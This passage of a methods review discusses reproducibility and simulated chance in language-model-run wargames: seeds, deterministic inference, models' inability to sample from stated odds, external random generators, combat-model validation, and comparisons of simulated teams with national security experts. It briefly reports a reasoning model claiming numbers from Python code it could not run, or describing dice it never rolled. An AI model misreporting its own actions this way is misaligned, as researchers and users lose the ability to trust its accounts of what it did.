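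Researchers can also reduce the problem by using FP32, which takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations.

### What a commercial service lets the researcher fix

Researchers who use a model through a company's interface benefit from these measures only if the company adopts them, and they can change only the settings the company accepts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" outputs in its 2024 documentation, even though it offered a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each answer that helps users notice changes to the system.

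Temperature has since become a less dependable control because some newer models reject or ignore the setting. Companies may also update a model without changing its name. Since the rules differ between models and change over time, a methods section should give the date the researcher checked them.

A simple test is to send the same request repeatedly with the same seed and compare the answers. Even if 20 answers are identical, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of different answers is 14%. The researcher should spread the requests over several days and times of day, because 20 requests sent within a minute may all run under similar traffic. The test prompt should also produce text as long as the game's, since short answers rarely reveal the variation.

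### What a fixed seed is for

The clearest use of a seed is debugging. If the program crashes when Sudland draws the storm card after a failed blockade, the programmer can use the seed to recreate the same cards and dice, fix the fault and check that the crash no longer happens. The seed works for the game's own dice even if the model is nondeterministic, because the random number generator runs in the researcher's program. To recreate the players' moves as well, the program can read them from the saved text of the original run instead of calling the model again.

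A seed also helps an auditor check a published result, because anyone with the program and the seed can confirm that the reported dice rolls are the ones the program produced. With an open-weight model, the auditor can check the model's text too. Rinberg and colleagues describe related work by Karvonen and colleagues in which a checker with the same seed compares the reported tokens with those from a trusted copy. Within 300 tokens, the checker could reliably detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Without such a check, a provider might substitute a cheaper version of the model and the researcher wouldn't notice.

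Fixed seeds also help with paired comparisons that use common random numbers. However, repeating one seed can't be used to estimate how likely an outcome is. If Norland strikes in 9% of runs at temperature 1, only a minority of seeds produce a strike. With deterministic software, running one of those seeds 100 times would give 100 strikes. These are copies of one observation, and treating them as independent would suggest that Norland nearly always attacks. To estimate the rate, the researcher needs a different seed for each run.

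### Choosing a seed after seeing the result

Any seed will do, including the 42 in vLLM's examples, if the researcher picks it in advance. The results become misleading when someone tries several seeds and keeps the one with the most interesting result. If a crisis ends in war 30% of the time, ten seeds have a 97% chance of producing at least one war, and they will almost certainly produce at least one peaceful ending. A researcher could therefore publish a reproducible example of either outcome, and readers could use the seed to confirm only that the run happened.

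The same problem affects comparisons based on many runs. Suppose Norland's policy has no effect, and the researcher compares runs with and without it using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the researcher repeats the comparison with five sets of seeds and reports the most favourable set, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 23%, and with 20 sets it rises to 64%. Someone who changes the seed because a first result "looked odd" may do this without meaning to mislead.

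The remedy is to write down the seeds before the first run, for instance 1 to 60, and report every result. Researchers who add runs later should explain when and why they did so. They can still use a striking run as an illustration if they also state how often its outcome occurred.

Discarded runs can introduce the same bias. Suppose 6 of 30 games crash because their histories become too long for the model, and 6 of the 24 completed games, or 25%, end in war. If long games are usually the violent ones, all six crashed games might have ended in war, and the true rate would be 12 out of 30, or 40%. Researchers should decide beforehand how to handle crashes, refusals and illegal moves, and report how many runs each rule removed from each condition.

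### The argument against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical outputs should not be the default goal. A language model represents a probability distribution over possible answers, and they argue that reducing it to a single answer per prompt hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. They report that a model can look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt yet often fail when the wording changes. Rare, dangerous answers may appear only after many samples. Methods that sample several chains of reasoning and compare their conclusions also work much worse when all the chains are the same.

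They distinguish between bitwise determinism, where every run gives exactly the same output, and distributional reproducibility, where outputs differ but their frequencies stay the same. They also describe semantic stability, where the wording may change but the meaning doesn't. They think stable frequencies and meaning should take priority, but accept that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken anything) and some scientific audits.

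Their criticism is a convincing argument against judging a model by one answer at temperature zero. In the crisis game, greedy decoding would never show the strike that occurs in 9% of runs at temperature 1. But the criticism applies to greedy decoding, not to deterministic software. Joshi and colleagues combine the two by including "no sampling" in their definition of bitwise determinism. Qin and colleagues require identical results only when the prompt and the initial state of the sampler are the same. Under that definition, 300 seeds can give 300 different answers, and the researcher can reproduce any of them. If a dangerous answer has a true rate of 1%, 300 seeded runs have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once, the same as 300 unseeded runs.

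The slowdown from determinism is a better objection when the aim is to estimate a rate. If deterministic software takes 1.6 times as long, as in the improved version from Thinking Machines Lab, the computing time for 100 ordinary runs is enough for only 62 deterministic ones. The standard error is then 27% larger, and the repeatability doesn't make the estimate more accurate. With an overhead of 4% to 17%, as Xin and colleagues report, the same time would be enough for 85 to 96 runs, and the choice would matter much less. Until such methods are widely available, it makes sense to use ordinary software for the main set of runs and deterministic software for debugging or examining a particular turn.

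### What a report should record

Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough computing time sample several runs and report the average accuracy, average answer length and error bars. They recommend FP32 for researchers who have computing time for only one greedy run. A wargame needs a fuller record, because its results also depend on dice, cards and rulings.

| What to record | Details | Why it matters |
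|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, any system fingerprint | A provider may change the model without changing its name |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, reasoning level, and whether the service accepted them | An ignored setting has no effect on the results |
| Seeds | Separate seeds for dice, cards and text sampling, with the date on which the researcher chose them | Readers can repeat the draws and check for selection |
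| The draws themselves | Every card, roll and accident, with its turn and the odds used | A seed may give different draws in a later version of the program |
| Text | Every prompt, answer and ruling in full | The text survives even if nobody can generate it again |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the game and serving software, number format, GPU type and count, batch size, deterministic mode | Each of these can change a close choice of token |
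| Runs | Every run started, including crashed and discarded ones, with the reason for each exclusion | Readers can recalculate the results under a different rule |

Users of a commercial service usually can't find out the GPU type or batch size, and should say so. If storage or confidentiality forces a choice, the text and the draws are more useful than the seeds. A reader can use them to follow every turn even after the company has withdrawn the model, while seeds are useful only as long as someone can still run the same program.

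## Tests of language models asked to produce random outcomes

A log of die rolls is useful only if the dice were actually rolled. When a language model runs a game, its prompt may say that each blockade has a 15% chance of causing an accident and leave the model to decide whether one happens. The software draws tokens at random, so chance affects whether the model writes "accident" or "no accident", but the probability of an accident is usually not 15%.

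### Why the draw ignores the rule

The 15% in the prompt affects the draw only through the probabilities the model computes for its tokens. To follow the rule, the model would have to give "accident" a probability of 0.15 when it writes the outcome. It may fail to do this even if it can state the rule correctly.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured this mismatch in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. When asked for one toss of a coin described as landing heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. It could generally interpret such descriptions. For five of the six kinds of distribution in the study, it correctly stated the kind and its parameters at least 90% of the time.

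Larger models often err in the other direction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for an outcome that should be A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. It answered A every time, and switched to B when they swapped the percentages. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave the correct 70% and 30%. A referee that behaved like this would never produce an accident with a 15% chance, because "no accident" is always more likely.

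Raising the temperature is not a practical fix. On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's top-scoring answer had a raw score more than 14 points above the second. At temperature T, a gap of 14 makes the top answer exp(14 / T) times as likely as the second. A 70/30 split requires a ratio of 7/3, so T would have to be 14 / ln(7/3), or about 16.5, but the service accepted a maximum of 2. The right temperature would also differ from one event to the next. Arabi and colleagues used the correct answer to pick the best temperature for each distribution separately, and still removed only 19% of their model's error.

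### A thousand draws from 11 models

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, ranging from a yes-or-no event with a 70% chance to distributions with occasional extreme values. They collected 1,000 draws in two ways. In a batch, the model wrote all 1,000 values in one answer. In separate calls, it wrote one value per request without seeing earlier ones. A game usually falls between the two, because the referee makes one draw at a time but can see earlier results in its prompt.

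To decide whether a set of draws matched its target, they used goodness-of-fit tests. For outcomes that can be counted, the chi-square test compares the observed number O of each outcome with the expected number E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a model makes 1,000 draws for the 15% accident and reports 180 accidents. The expected numbers are 150 accidents and 850 turns without one, so χ² is 30²/150 + 30²/850, or 7.06. Zhao and colleagues used a 1% threshold. With two possible outcomes, a correct sampler's χ² exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, so the model fails the test. Any count from 121 to 179 would have passed.

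For continuous distributions, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of values below each point in two samples and takes the largest gap. With 1,000 values from the model and 1,000 from a reliable generator, a gap of just over 7 percentage points is enough for the model to fail.

In batches, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions, and the best, GPT-4o, passed six. In separate calls, Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70% event, and the other ten models passed none.

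A failure on this test doesn't always matter. With 1,000 draws, a model that produced accidents 18% of the time instead of 15% would fail the test about half the time, though few players would notice the difference. Zhao and colleagues therefore also reported the size of the error, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the sampled values would have to move to match the target. For a yes-or-no event, it is the difference between the two probabilities.

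The errors in separate calls were large. On the 70% event, eight of the 11 models were off by 0.27 to 0.32. Five of them had an error of exactly 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 expected from always answering yes. The most likely explanation is that these five always answered yes and that the random sample used for comparison contained 68% yes answers instead of 70%. For a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, most models had errors of 0.15 to 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answered 0.5.

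Llama 4's success does not show that a model will be accurate at other odds. Jang and colleagues found that an older relative, Llama 3.1 8B, also came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target but missed a fair coin by 0.41, giving one side about 91% of the time. A researcher relying on a model's draws would have to test it with the odds and wording that the game uses.

### Why an earlier study found higher pass rates

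Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, had reported higher pass rates with older models. When they asked Claude 2.1 to name the distribution first, its samples from a uniform distribution passed 55% of the time. GPT-3.5 reached 50% on the bell-shaped normal distribution. Zhao and colleagues took these results to suggest that leading models can approximate a target distribution. Many of the other pass rates were zero, however, and Gu, Pang and colleagues concluded that models understand probabilities but struggle to sample from them.

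Much of the difference in pass rates probably comes from the number of draws. Gu, Pang and colleagues asked for 100 values at a time. If an accident is supposed to have a 15% chance, a model that produces anywhere from 6 to 24 accidents in 100 draws passes a chi-square test at the 1% level. A model with a true rate of 20% would pass about 87% of the time with 100 draws, but only about 5% of the time with 1,000. The earlier study also requested values only in batches. Its pass rates are shares of repeated attempts at one distribution, while Zhao and colleagues counted how many of 15 distributions each model passed.

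The values in a batch can also follow a predictable order, which neither test detects because a goodness-of-fit test checks only how often each value occurs. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), by Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports batches from Gemini 2.5 Pro in which the values repeated every ten places. Anyone who has seen the first ten values of such a list can predict the rest, even if the frequencies are perfect. The first value of a batch was also biased, so a referee that wrote a new list of rolls every turn and used the first one would get biased rolls.

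When Gu, De and colleagues instead requested values one at a time and showed the model all its previous answers, it produced whole numbers from 0 to 9 with reasonably accurate frequencies, but it tended not to repeat numbers it had just used. People make a similar mistake when they think a die is less likely to roll a six if it has just rolled one. In a game, this tendency could make a second accident too unlikely straight after the first.

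### Favourite numbers and positions

Gu, De and colleagues mainly tested Google's Gemini models and the open-weight Qwen3 family, using 1,024 separate calls per distribution in most experiments. The models favoured particular numbers, such as 7 and 42. Jang and colleagues found the same bias in GPT-4o, which chose 7 in 97% of its draws from 1 to 10 and 42 in 78% of its draws from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time.

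The order of the options also affected the results. A model asked to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire" favored "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favored "left" and "right". A designer who has a model draw from an event deck could therefore change the odds of a storm by reordering the list of cards.

The language of the prompt can have a similar effect. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models asked to toss a coin gave heads and tails almost equally often when the prompt was in one language, but strongly favoured one side when it was in another. Models therefore don't fail every such test, but an ability that depends on the prompt's language is a poor basis for a game.

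Gu, De and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2, then went as high as 10. Higher temperatures brought the frequencies somewhat closer to the target, but every distribution still failed. At the extreme settings, the models also failed more often to answer in the required format.

The bias appears to grow during post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Gu, De and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to the digits 0 to 9 before and after post-training. An unbiased model would assign each digit 10%.

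| Model | Least likely digit | Most likely digit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, finished | Below 0.01% | 66% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 6% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 7B, finished | 0.02% | 69% |

Jang and colleagues found that the average error of a related model, OLMo 2, rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base version to 0.44 at the end. Base models are also unreliable. The three they examined in most detail each missed two of five targets by more than 0.20.

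### A guard that the attacker can predict

These biases also affect models that play a side, because some good strategies are random. Gu, De and colleagues tested this with a security patrol. A model guards four servers and can inspect one per request. An attacker watches which servers the model inspects, then attacks the one it inspects least often. The attack fails only if the model is inspecting that server. The model does best by inspecting each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 75%.

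The prompt told the model to choose each server with equal probability and explained why. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, leaving A and D almost unguarded. An attacker who chose D would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did equally badly, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three, would have let the attacker succeed 96.6% of the time. Choosing the servers with equal probability would have reduced that to 75%.

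Gu, De and colleagues calculated the success rates from the inspection frequencies, assuming an attacker who already knew them. No attacker took part in the experiment. A real one would need some time to learn the pattern, but not much when two of the four servers are almost never inspected. If Norland's model had to patrol four channels through the strait, Sudland could exploit the same pattern. The researcher might then blame Norland's strategy for a defeat caused by the model's inability to carry it out.

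### A 15% accident over ten turns

Suppose a referee model is meant to give an accident a 15% chance on each of ten turns, but the actual chance is 2% or 40%. If the probability q is the same every turn and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − q)^10.

| Probability actually applied | Average accidents in ten turns | At least one | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
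| 2% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 80% | 18% |
| 40% | 4.0 | 99% | 83% |

At an accident rate of 2%, most games have no accidents, while at 40% a typical game has four and accidents dominate its history. The designer's rules are the same in both cases. If a researcher changed the referee model between two sets of games, the resulting difference in accident rate could change the war rate even if the players behaved exactly as before.

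Models can get the frequency of very rare events wrong by a larger factor. An event with a 0.5% chance each turn should occur in about 5% of ten-turn games. At the 67.8% rate that Qwen2.5 gave its biased coin, the event would occur in practically every game. Arabi and colleagues trained the model to match stated probabilities, which lowered its figure for the coin to 4.1%. That is still eight times too high, and at that rate the event would occur in 34% of games.

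Counting the accidents afterwards would reveal whether a referee always used the same wrong probability. In 20 games of ten turns, a 15% chance should produce about 30 accidents, and a 2% chance only about four. But the model's probabilities depend on its whole prompt, so the real odds may change with the story. If a referee used 2% on calm turns and 40% on tense ones, and two thirds of the turns were calm, the overall rate would be 14.7%. The total would be close to the expected 30, but the accidents would be concentrated in the tense turns, where they could do the most damage. Nobody has measured whether referees do this in crisis games, but the effects of list order and language suggest that it is a real possibility. Such a shift in the odds would undermine any comparison in which the players' instructions change the tone of the game.

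Language models can also vary numerical results too little. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write descriptions of people whose heights should average 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The models produced standard deviations of 0.9 to 5.6 cm. A language-model referee that drew casualties this way would give nearly the same figure each time, which is close to expected-value adjudication even though the rules call for a random draw.

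### Drawing the number outside the model

The remedy is to let ordinary software make the draw. Before the referee writes anything, the game program generates a number between 0 and 1, compares it with 0.15, and records the turn, the event, the odds, the number and the result. If the number is 0.12, the program reports an accident to the referee, which only has to describe the consequences. Payne's nuclear tournament worked roughly this way, since the program rather than the players determined when an accident occurred.

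When the model has to set the odds itself, for instance as umpire in a matrix game, the program should save the model's percentage before drawing the random number. If the model had already received a draw of 0.65, it could determine the outcome by setting the odds at 60% or 70%.

Models can also use a random number correctly when they receive one. Gu, De and colleagues put a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a choice from a list. Given seven colours and the number 0.639, Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts and chose purple, the fifth colour, because the number fell in the fifth part. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for the digits 0 to 9, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the normal distribution. On the digits, the four larger models all had a p-value of 0.23, probably because they received the same random numbers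 and converted nearly all of them identically. If so, the remaining deviation came from the numbers, not the models.

This method would help a model that has to play a random strategy. The game program could give Norland's player a new random number each turn, with instructions for using it to choose a channel to patrol. The number must stay out of the opponent's prompt, and the method works only if the player follows the instructions. An ordinary accident roll does not need the model, because a program can compare two numbers faster and without error.

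A model that writes and runs its own sampling code can still produce repeated or biased results. Gu, Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote correct sampling code for all five of their distributions, but they judged the code by whether it called the right function. When Gu, De and colleagues let Gemini models run such code, separate calls kept producing the same results, probably because each call started a fresh copy of the software with the same seed. Telling the model to take its seed from the clock solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always use the clock, and calls made at almost the same moment could still give biased results. Gu, De and colleagues suggest giving the model access to a random number generator that keeps its state between calls.

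The game program also has to write the log, because a model can report a roll that never took place. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, collected 75,600 random numbers from six models. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, shows its reasoning before it answers. In more than 60% of cases it proposed using a Python function, and it often reported a number from running the function, although it could not run code. At other times it described rolling dice or flipping coins.

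An external generator guarantees only that the draw follows the odds it receives. The referee may still play down an accident or narrate a failed blockade as a partial success, so someone has to compare the narration with the log. The generator also does not supply the odds. Gu, Pang and colleagues asked models to simulate social media users with low, medium or high activity, without saying how often such users post or comment. Writing code did not help, and most models wrote programs that drew random numbers but ignored the activity level.

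## Whether simulated chance matches real uncertainty

A wargame can use a fair die and still give an event the wrong odds. Rolling the die more times can't show whether Norland's even odds of a successful blockade are realistic, so it matters where the designer got them.

### Where odds come from

In his dissertation at RAND's graduate school, *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, Cady (2018) reviewed four sources of data for US combat simulations. The table gives his ratings, and the last column gives a possible check for each source.

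| Source | Amount of data | Detail | Realism | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past battles | Low | Moderate | High | Predict battles that played no part in setting the odds |
| Weapon trials | Low | High | Moderate | Compare with results from exercises or combat |
| Other computer models | High | High | Low | Trace their inputs back to measurements |
| Expert judgement | Moderate | Low | High | Compare the experts' forecasts with known outcomes |

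Most simulations mix these sources. In the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS), a US model of individual weapons and vehicles, many hit and kill probabilities came from trials by manufacturers and the Army. Experts then lowered many of them, because trials usually take place in better conditions than combat. The resulting probabilities can still be wrong. According to Cady, two researchers recreating the Battle of the Little Bighorn in JCATS found a case in which moving targets were easier to hit than stationary ones.

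Experts also judged JCATS as a whole in its official validation, where 22 of them rated the results of 424 tests on a scale of 1 to 5. Such ratings can catch implausible results, but not a mistake that all the experts share. Comparing experts' forecasts with what happens is a stricter check. If an expert gives a 70% chance to each of 30 independent events, about 21 should happen, and fewer than 16 or more than 26 would suggest that the expert's estimates are wrong.

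Game designers may also choose odds to give both sides a reasonable chance of winning. Test games between equally skilled players can show whether both sides have that chance, but a balanced game about a one-sided war has unrealistic odds.

Cady compared JCATS's standard values for behaviour such as shooting accuracy and rate of fire with values measured at the US Army's National Training Center in California, where lasers and sensors record shots and hits in mock battles. In 300 runs of an armoured battle and four variations of it, the choice of values had a highly significant effect on relative losses, the rate at which forces shrank and the volume of fire. The experiment doesn't establish which values are closer to those in real combat, since soldiers in an exercise don't fear death.

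### A combat model against 76 battles

The most direct way to test a model is to compare its results with past battles. Lawrence (2019), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part V)*, reprints the results of a 1990s test of the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model. The test covered 76 battles fought by units of roughly battalion size, 23 from the First World War, 23 from the Second and 30 from later wars.

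Lawrence (2019) describes the method in *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)*. The testers entered each battle's forces and conditions, assumed that both sides' troops were equally effective, and compared the predicted winner with the real one. They then used the result to estimate how effective each side had been, and ran the battle again with that estimate. The table compares both runs with the rule that the larger side wins.

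| Correct winner | All 76 battles | First World War | Later wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, equal effectiveness | 68% | 57% | About 75% |
| Model, adjusted effectiveness | 84% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Larger side wins | 67% | 74% | 64% |

Without the adjustment, the model did no better overall than counting soldiers. It did worse for the First World War, even though the testers had multiplied its casualty rates for that war by four. For later wars, which it was designed for, the model beat counting soldiers by about 11 percentage points.

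The adjusted figures look much better, but they are partly fitted because the adjustment for each battle came from that same battle. Lawrence acknowledges that this would make the exercise meaningless unless the estimates were fairly consistent from battle to battle, and he lists them so that readers can judge. A stronger test would be to estimate an army's effectiveness from some battles and use that estimate to predict the winners of others.

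Casualties were harder to predict. *Validating A Combat Model (Part XIII)* (Lawrence, 2019) measures the error as the difference in percentage points between a force's predicted and actual losses. In one battle, the attacker lost 9.6% of its troops and the model predicted 20.6%, an error of 11 points. After corrections for short battles and for troops who kept fighting despite heavy losses, predictions for attackers were within 5 points in 60% to 75% of battles, depending on the period. Predictions for defenders were within 10 points in about 55% to 75%. The model still missed by more than 10 points for 11 attackers and by more than 25 points for 16 defenders.

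A designer could use these errors to decide how much chance to include. The model is deterministic, so it gives one casualty figure per battle. If 70% of its errors are within 5 points and they roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 5 points. A game that used the model's predictions as averages could add random variation of about that size. This variation would represent both luck and everything the model leaves out.

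Lawrence worked for the institute that sold the model, though he says he started the test on his own initiative. Publishing the failures makes his account more credible. *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence 2017) also reports a December 1990 forecast of American casualties in the coming Gulf War. It was the lowest public estimate and, by his account, the most accurate. A forecast is better evidence than a fitted result, but this one covers only one war. Lawrence adds that most combat models then in use at the US Defense Department had never been validated.

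Historical data can also test a single entry in an odds table. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Modeling, Simulation & Wargaming*, one US Army rule implies that an attacker with three times the defender's strength wins half the time. The institute found no support for the rule in almost 400 years of battles. In the American Civil War, attackers won half their battles at lower odds, between 2.1 and 2.3 to 1.

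A designer shouldn't simply copy these frequencies into a table, because commanders choose when to attack. A commander who attacks with only twice the defender's strength may be relying on some other advantage, such as surprise. A player who orders the same attack without that advantage should have a lower chance of success than the historical record suggests.

General formulas for losses have a weak record too. The reinforcement model of Dewar and colleagues uses equations of a form that Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. Cady reports that in nearly all attempts to fit such equations to real battles, including Kursk and Iwo Jima, they predicted poorly without changes or extra variables. *Combat Models and Historical Data* likewise found them of limited use for the American Civil War.

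### Twenty missiles with the same unknown

A simulation whose odds are right on average can still produce too narrow a range of results. Suppose a fleet fires 20 missiles and its staff estimate that each has a 0.5 chance of hitting. If the program rolls separately for each missile, the average is 10 hits and the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2.

Now suppose the staff don't know whether the enemy can jam the missiles. If it can, every missile has a 0.3 chance of hitting; if it can't, every missile has a 0.7 chance. When both cases are equally plausible, the average is still 10 hits. The law of total variance, with p as the unknown hit probability, gives

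Var(hits) = E[20p(1 − p)] + Var(20p) = 4.2 + 16 = 20.2

The standard deviation is therefore 4.5, twice as large as before. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty about jamming, which affects all 20 missiles at once.

| Number of hits | Every missile at 0.5 | All at 0.3 or all at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 12% |
| 8 to 12 | 74% | 23% |
| 16 or more | 0.6% | 12% |

A staff that relied on the independent rolls would treat four hits as extremely unlikely, though it is about 20 times as likely if the hit probability is uncertain in this way. Firing more missiles would not average out the jamming uncertainty. With 200 missiles, the standard deviation of the share that hit falls to 3.5 percentage points if every missile has an even chance, but stays at about 20 points with the jamming uncertainty.

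### Drawing the unknown before rolling

The remedy is to draw at two levels. At the start of each run, the program draws the hit probability, either 0.3 or 0.7, and then uses it to roll for every missile in that run. If the program drew a new probability for each missile, the missiles would again be independent, each with an even chance of hitting, and the standard deviation would fall back to 2.2.

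In a game with human players, the umpire can make the first draw secretly before play begins, so that players can infer the result from what happens. If the first five missiles miss, the probability that the enemy is jamming them rises from 50% to about 99%, and a sensible commander would change the plan. If every missile instead has a fixed, independent 50% chance of hitting, five misses don't change the odds for the next shot.

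The analyst should report the results for each hit probability as well as the average. If a mission needs at least eight hits, it succeeds 87% of the time when every missile has an even chance of hitting. With two-level sampling it succeeds in 61% of runs, which is the average of a 23% success rate with jamming and almost 100% without it. A planner who sees both rates knows that finding out whether there will be jamming matters more than improving the details of the plan.

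Evidence can then change the odds of the first draw. If the fleet fires ten test missiles against the same kind of jamming equipment and six hit, the probability that the jamming fails rises from 50% to 84%. The test is useful only if it resembles combat.

Two-level sampling still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the possible values and their probabilities. The staff may have overlooked a case in which the hit probability is 0.1. Even so, a rough range usually describes their knowledge better than a single number they don't fully believe.

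### Accident rates with almost no data

Judgement matters most for rare events. Suppose 80 years have passed without an accidental nuclear war. If each year carries the same independent risk, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that risk is 3.7% per year, or 31% over a decade. The record is also compatible with a risk of one in a million per year.

A Bayesian calculation produces a single estimate that depends largely on the starting assumption. Treating every level of annual risk as equally plausible beforehand gives an average of 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives more weight to risks near 0 and 1 and produces an average of 0.6%. The historical record can't show which assumption is better. Weapons, warning systems and politics have also all changed over the 80 years.

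Analysts sometimes estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into steps for which they have better data. If three safeguards each fail one time in 100, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a power cut disables all three one time in 1,000, the real risk is about 1,000 times higher. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently is the same error as treating the missiles as independent when one jammer affects them all.

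When data are this scarce, the researcher can try a range of accident rates instead of choosing one. Suppose putting Norland's missiles on alert lowers the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack during a crisis from 5% to 2% but makes an accidental launch possible. The alert then reduces the total risk only if the chance of an accident is below about 3% for the crisis, or 0.3% per turn over ten turns. Someone who doubts the designer's accident rate can still use that threshold.

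A game that assumes a single accident rate could hide how much the result depends on that rate. If accidental launches occurred at a rate of 5% per action, the lowest accident rate in Payne's tournament, the alert would be a bad choice almost regardless of how well it deterred attacks.

Exploring assumptions can require many runs. Testing every combination of five unknowns at three values each takes 243 versions of a game, or 15,066 runs at 62 per version. A government also has to decide eventually, and choosing the alert implies a belief that accidents are rare enough. The threshold makes that belief explicit, so specialists can debate whether the evidence supports it. Assigning odds is more defensible for events with a usable record, such as weapon failures.

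### National security experts and simulated teams

A simulation may also try to represent uncertainty about human decisions. A language model's decisions vary between runs mainly because of token sampling, and nothing in the sampling procedure makes that variation match the variation between people. If a model strikes in nine runs out of 100, it does not follow that human leaders would strike 9% of the time.

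In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly. They recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The team then recommended a response. The researchers recorded which of 21 actions each team chose.

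OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with one model simulating a whole team of six people and their discussion. The researchers ran 80 games per configuration. For 16 of the 21 actions, they found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

Finding "no significant difference" is only weak evidence of agreement. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the difference between their rates of choosing an action has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points if about half of all teams choose it. The model's rate could therefore differ from the experts' by 10 or 15 points and still count as a match. The count also weights all actions equally, although firing on Chinese ships matters far more than gathering intelligence at home.

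The earlier conference version by Lamparth and colleagues covered the first 107 experts, in 21 teams, and reported 13 matches for GPT-3.5 and eight for GPT-4. It also found that both models responded to the weapon's stated accuracy and neither to the crew's training, whereas in the final version neither responded to accuracy and GPT-3.5 responded to training. These differences are a reason to be cautious about individual effects in either version.

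Longer simulated discussions made all three models more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues chose the discussion length for their final comparison after seeing these results, so some of the agreement between the models and the experts may come from fitting, as with the adjusted predictions in Lawrence's test.

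### Differences between people

The experiment's most important result for simulated chance is that changing the mix of players' backgrounds made no significant difference to the models' choices. Lamparth and colleagues gave each simulated player characteristics such as age, gender and professional experience, drawn from data on the first 107 experts. Even describing everyone on a team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate.

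This was in effect two-level sampling applied to people, in which the first draw should decide who takes part and the second what they do. The models' choices barely depended on who took part, so nearly all the variation came from the second draw.

A model can therefore match the experts' average but produce the wrong range of outcomes. Suppose half of all human teams are hawkish and choose a hostile action on 80% of turns, while the other half do so on 20%. Simulated teams that are all hostile on 50% of turns have the same average. Over ten turns, the number of hostile actions has a standard deviation of 3.3 for the human teams but only 1.6 for the simulated ones, if turns are otherwise independent. The simulation would produce too few consistently hostile games, which may be the ones that end in war.

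Real teams did show some consistency. According to Lamparth and colleagues, 94% of the expert teams that acted aggressively in the first move also acted aggressively in the second, compared with 65% of those that chose a de-escalatory action first. For GPT-4 the figures were 99% and 73%, a similar gap. The gaps for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were about half as large. GPT-4's consistency may have come from the text of the first move. It can't have come from the players' descriptions, since those had no measurable effect.

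All three models are now old, and newer ones may respond more to a player's description. Researchers can check this before relying on it by running a team of pacifists and a team of hawks through the same crisis. The problem isn't confined to old models, since those in Zhao and colleagues' study made people's heights too uniform even when the prompt gave the correct spread, and generating heights is a simpler task than imitating generals.

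The experts are an imperfect standard as well. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective, and people advising an imaginary president risk nothing. A model that reproduced the experts' choices exactly would still only show how such people play this game, and leaders may behave differently in a war.

### What a thousand runs of one model measure

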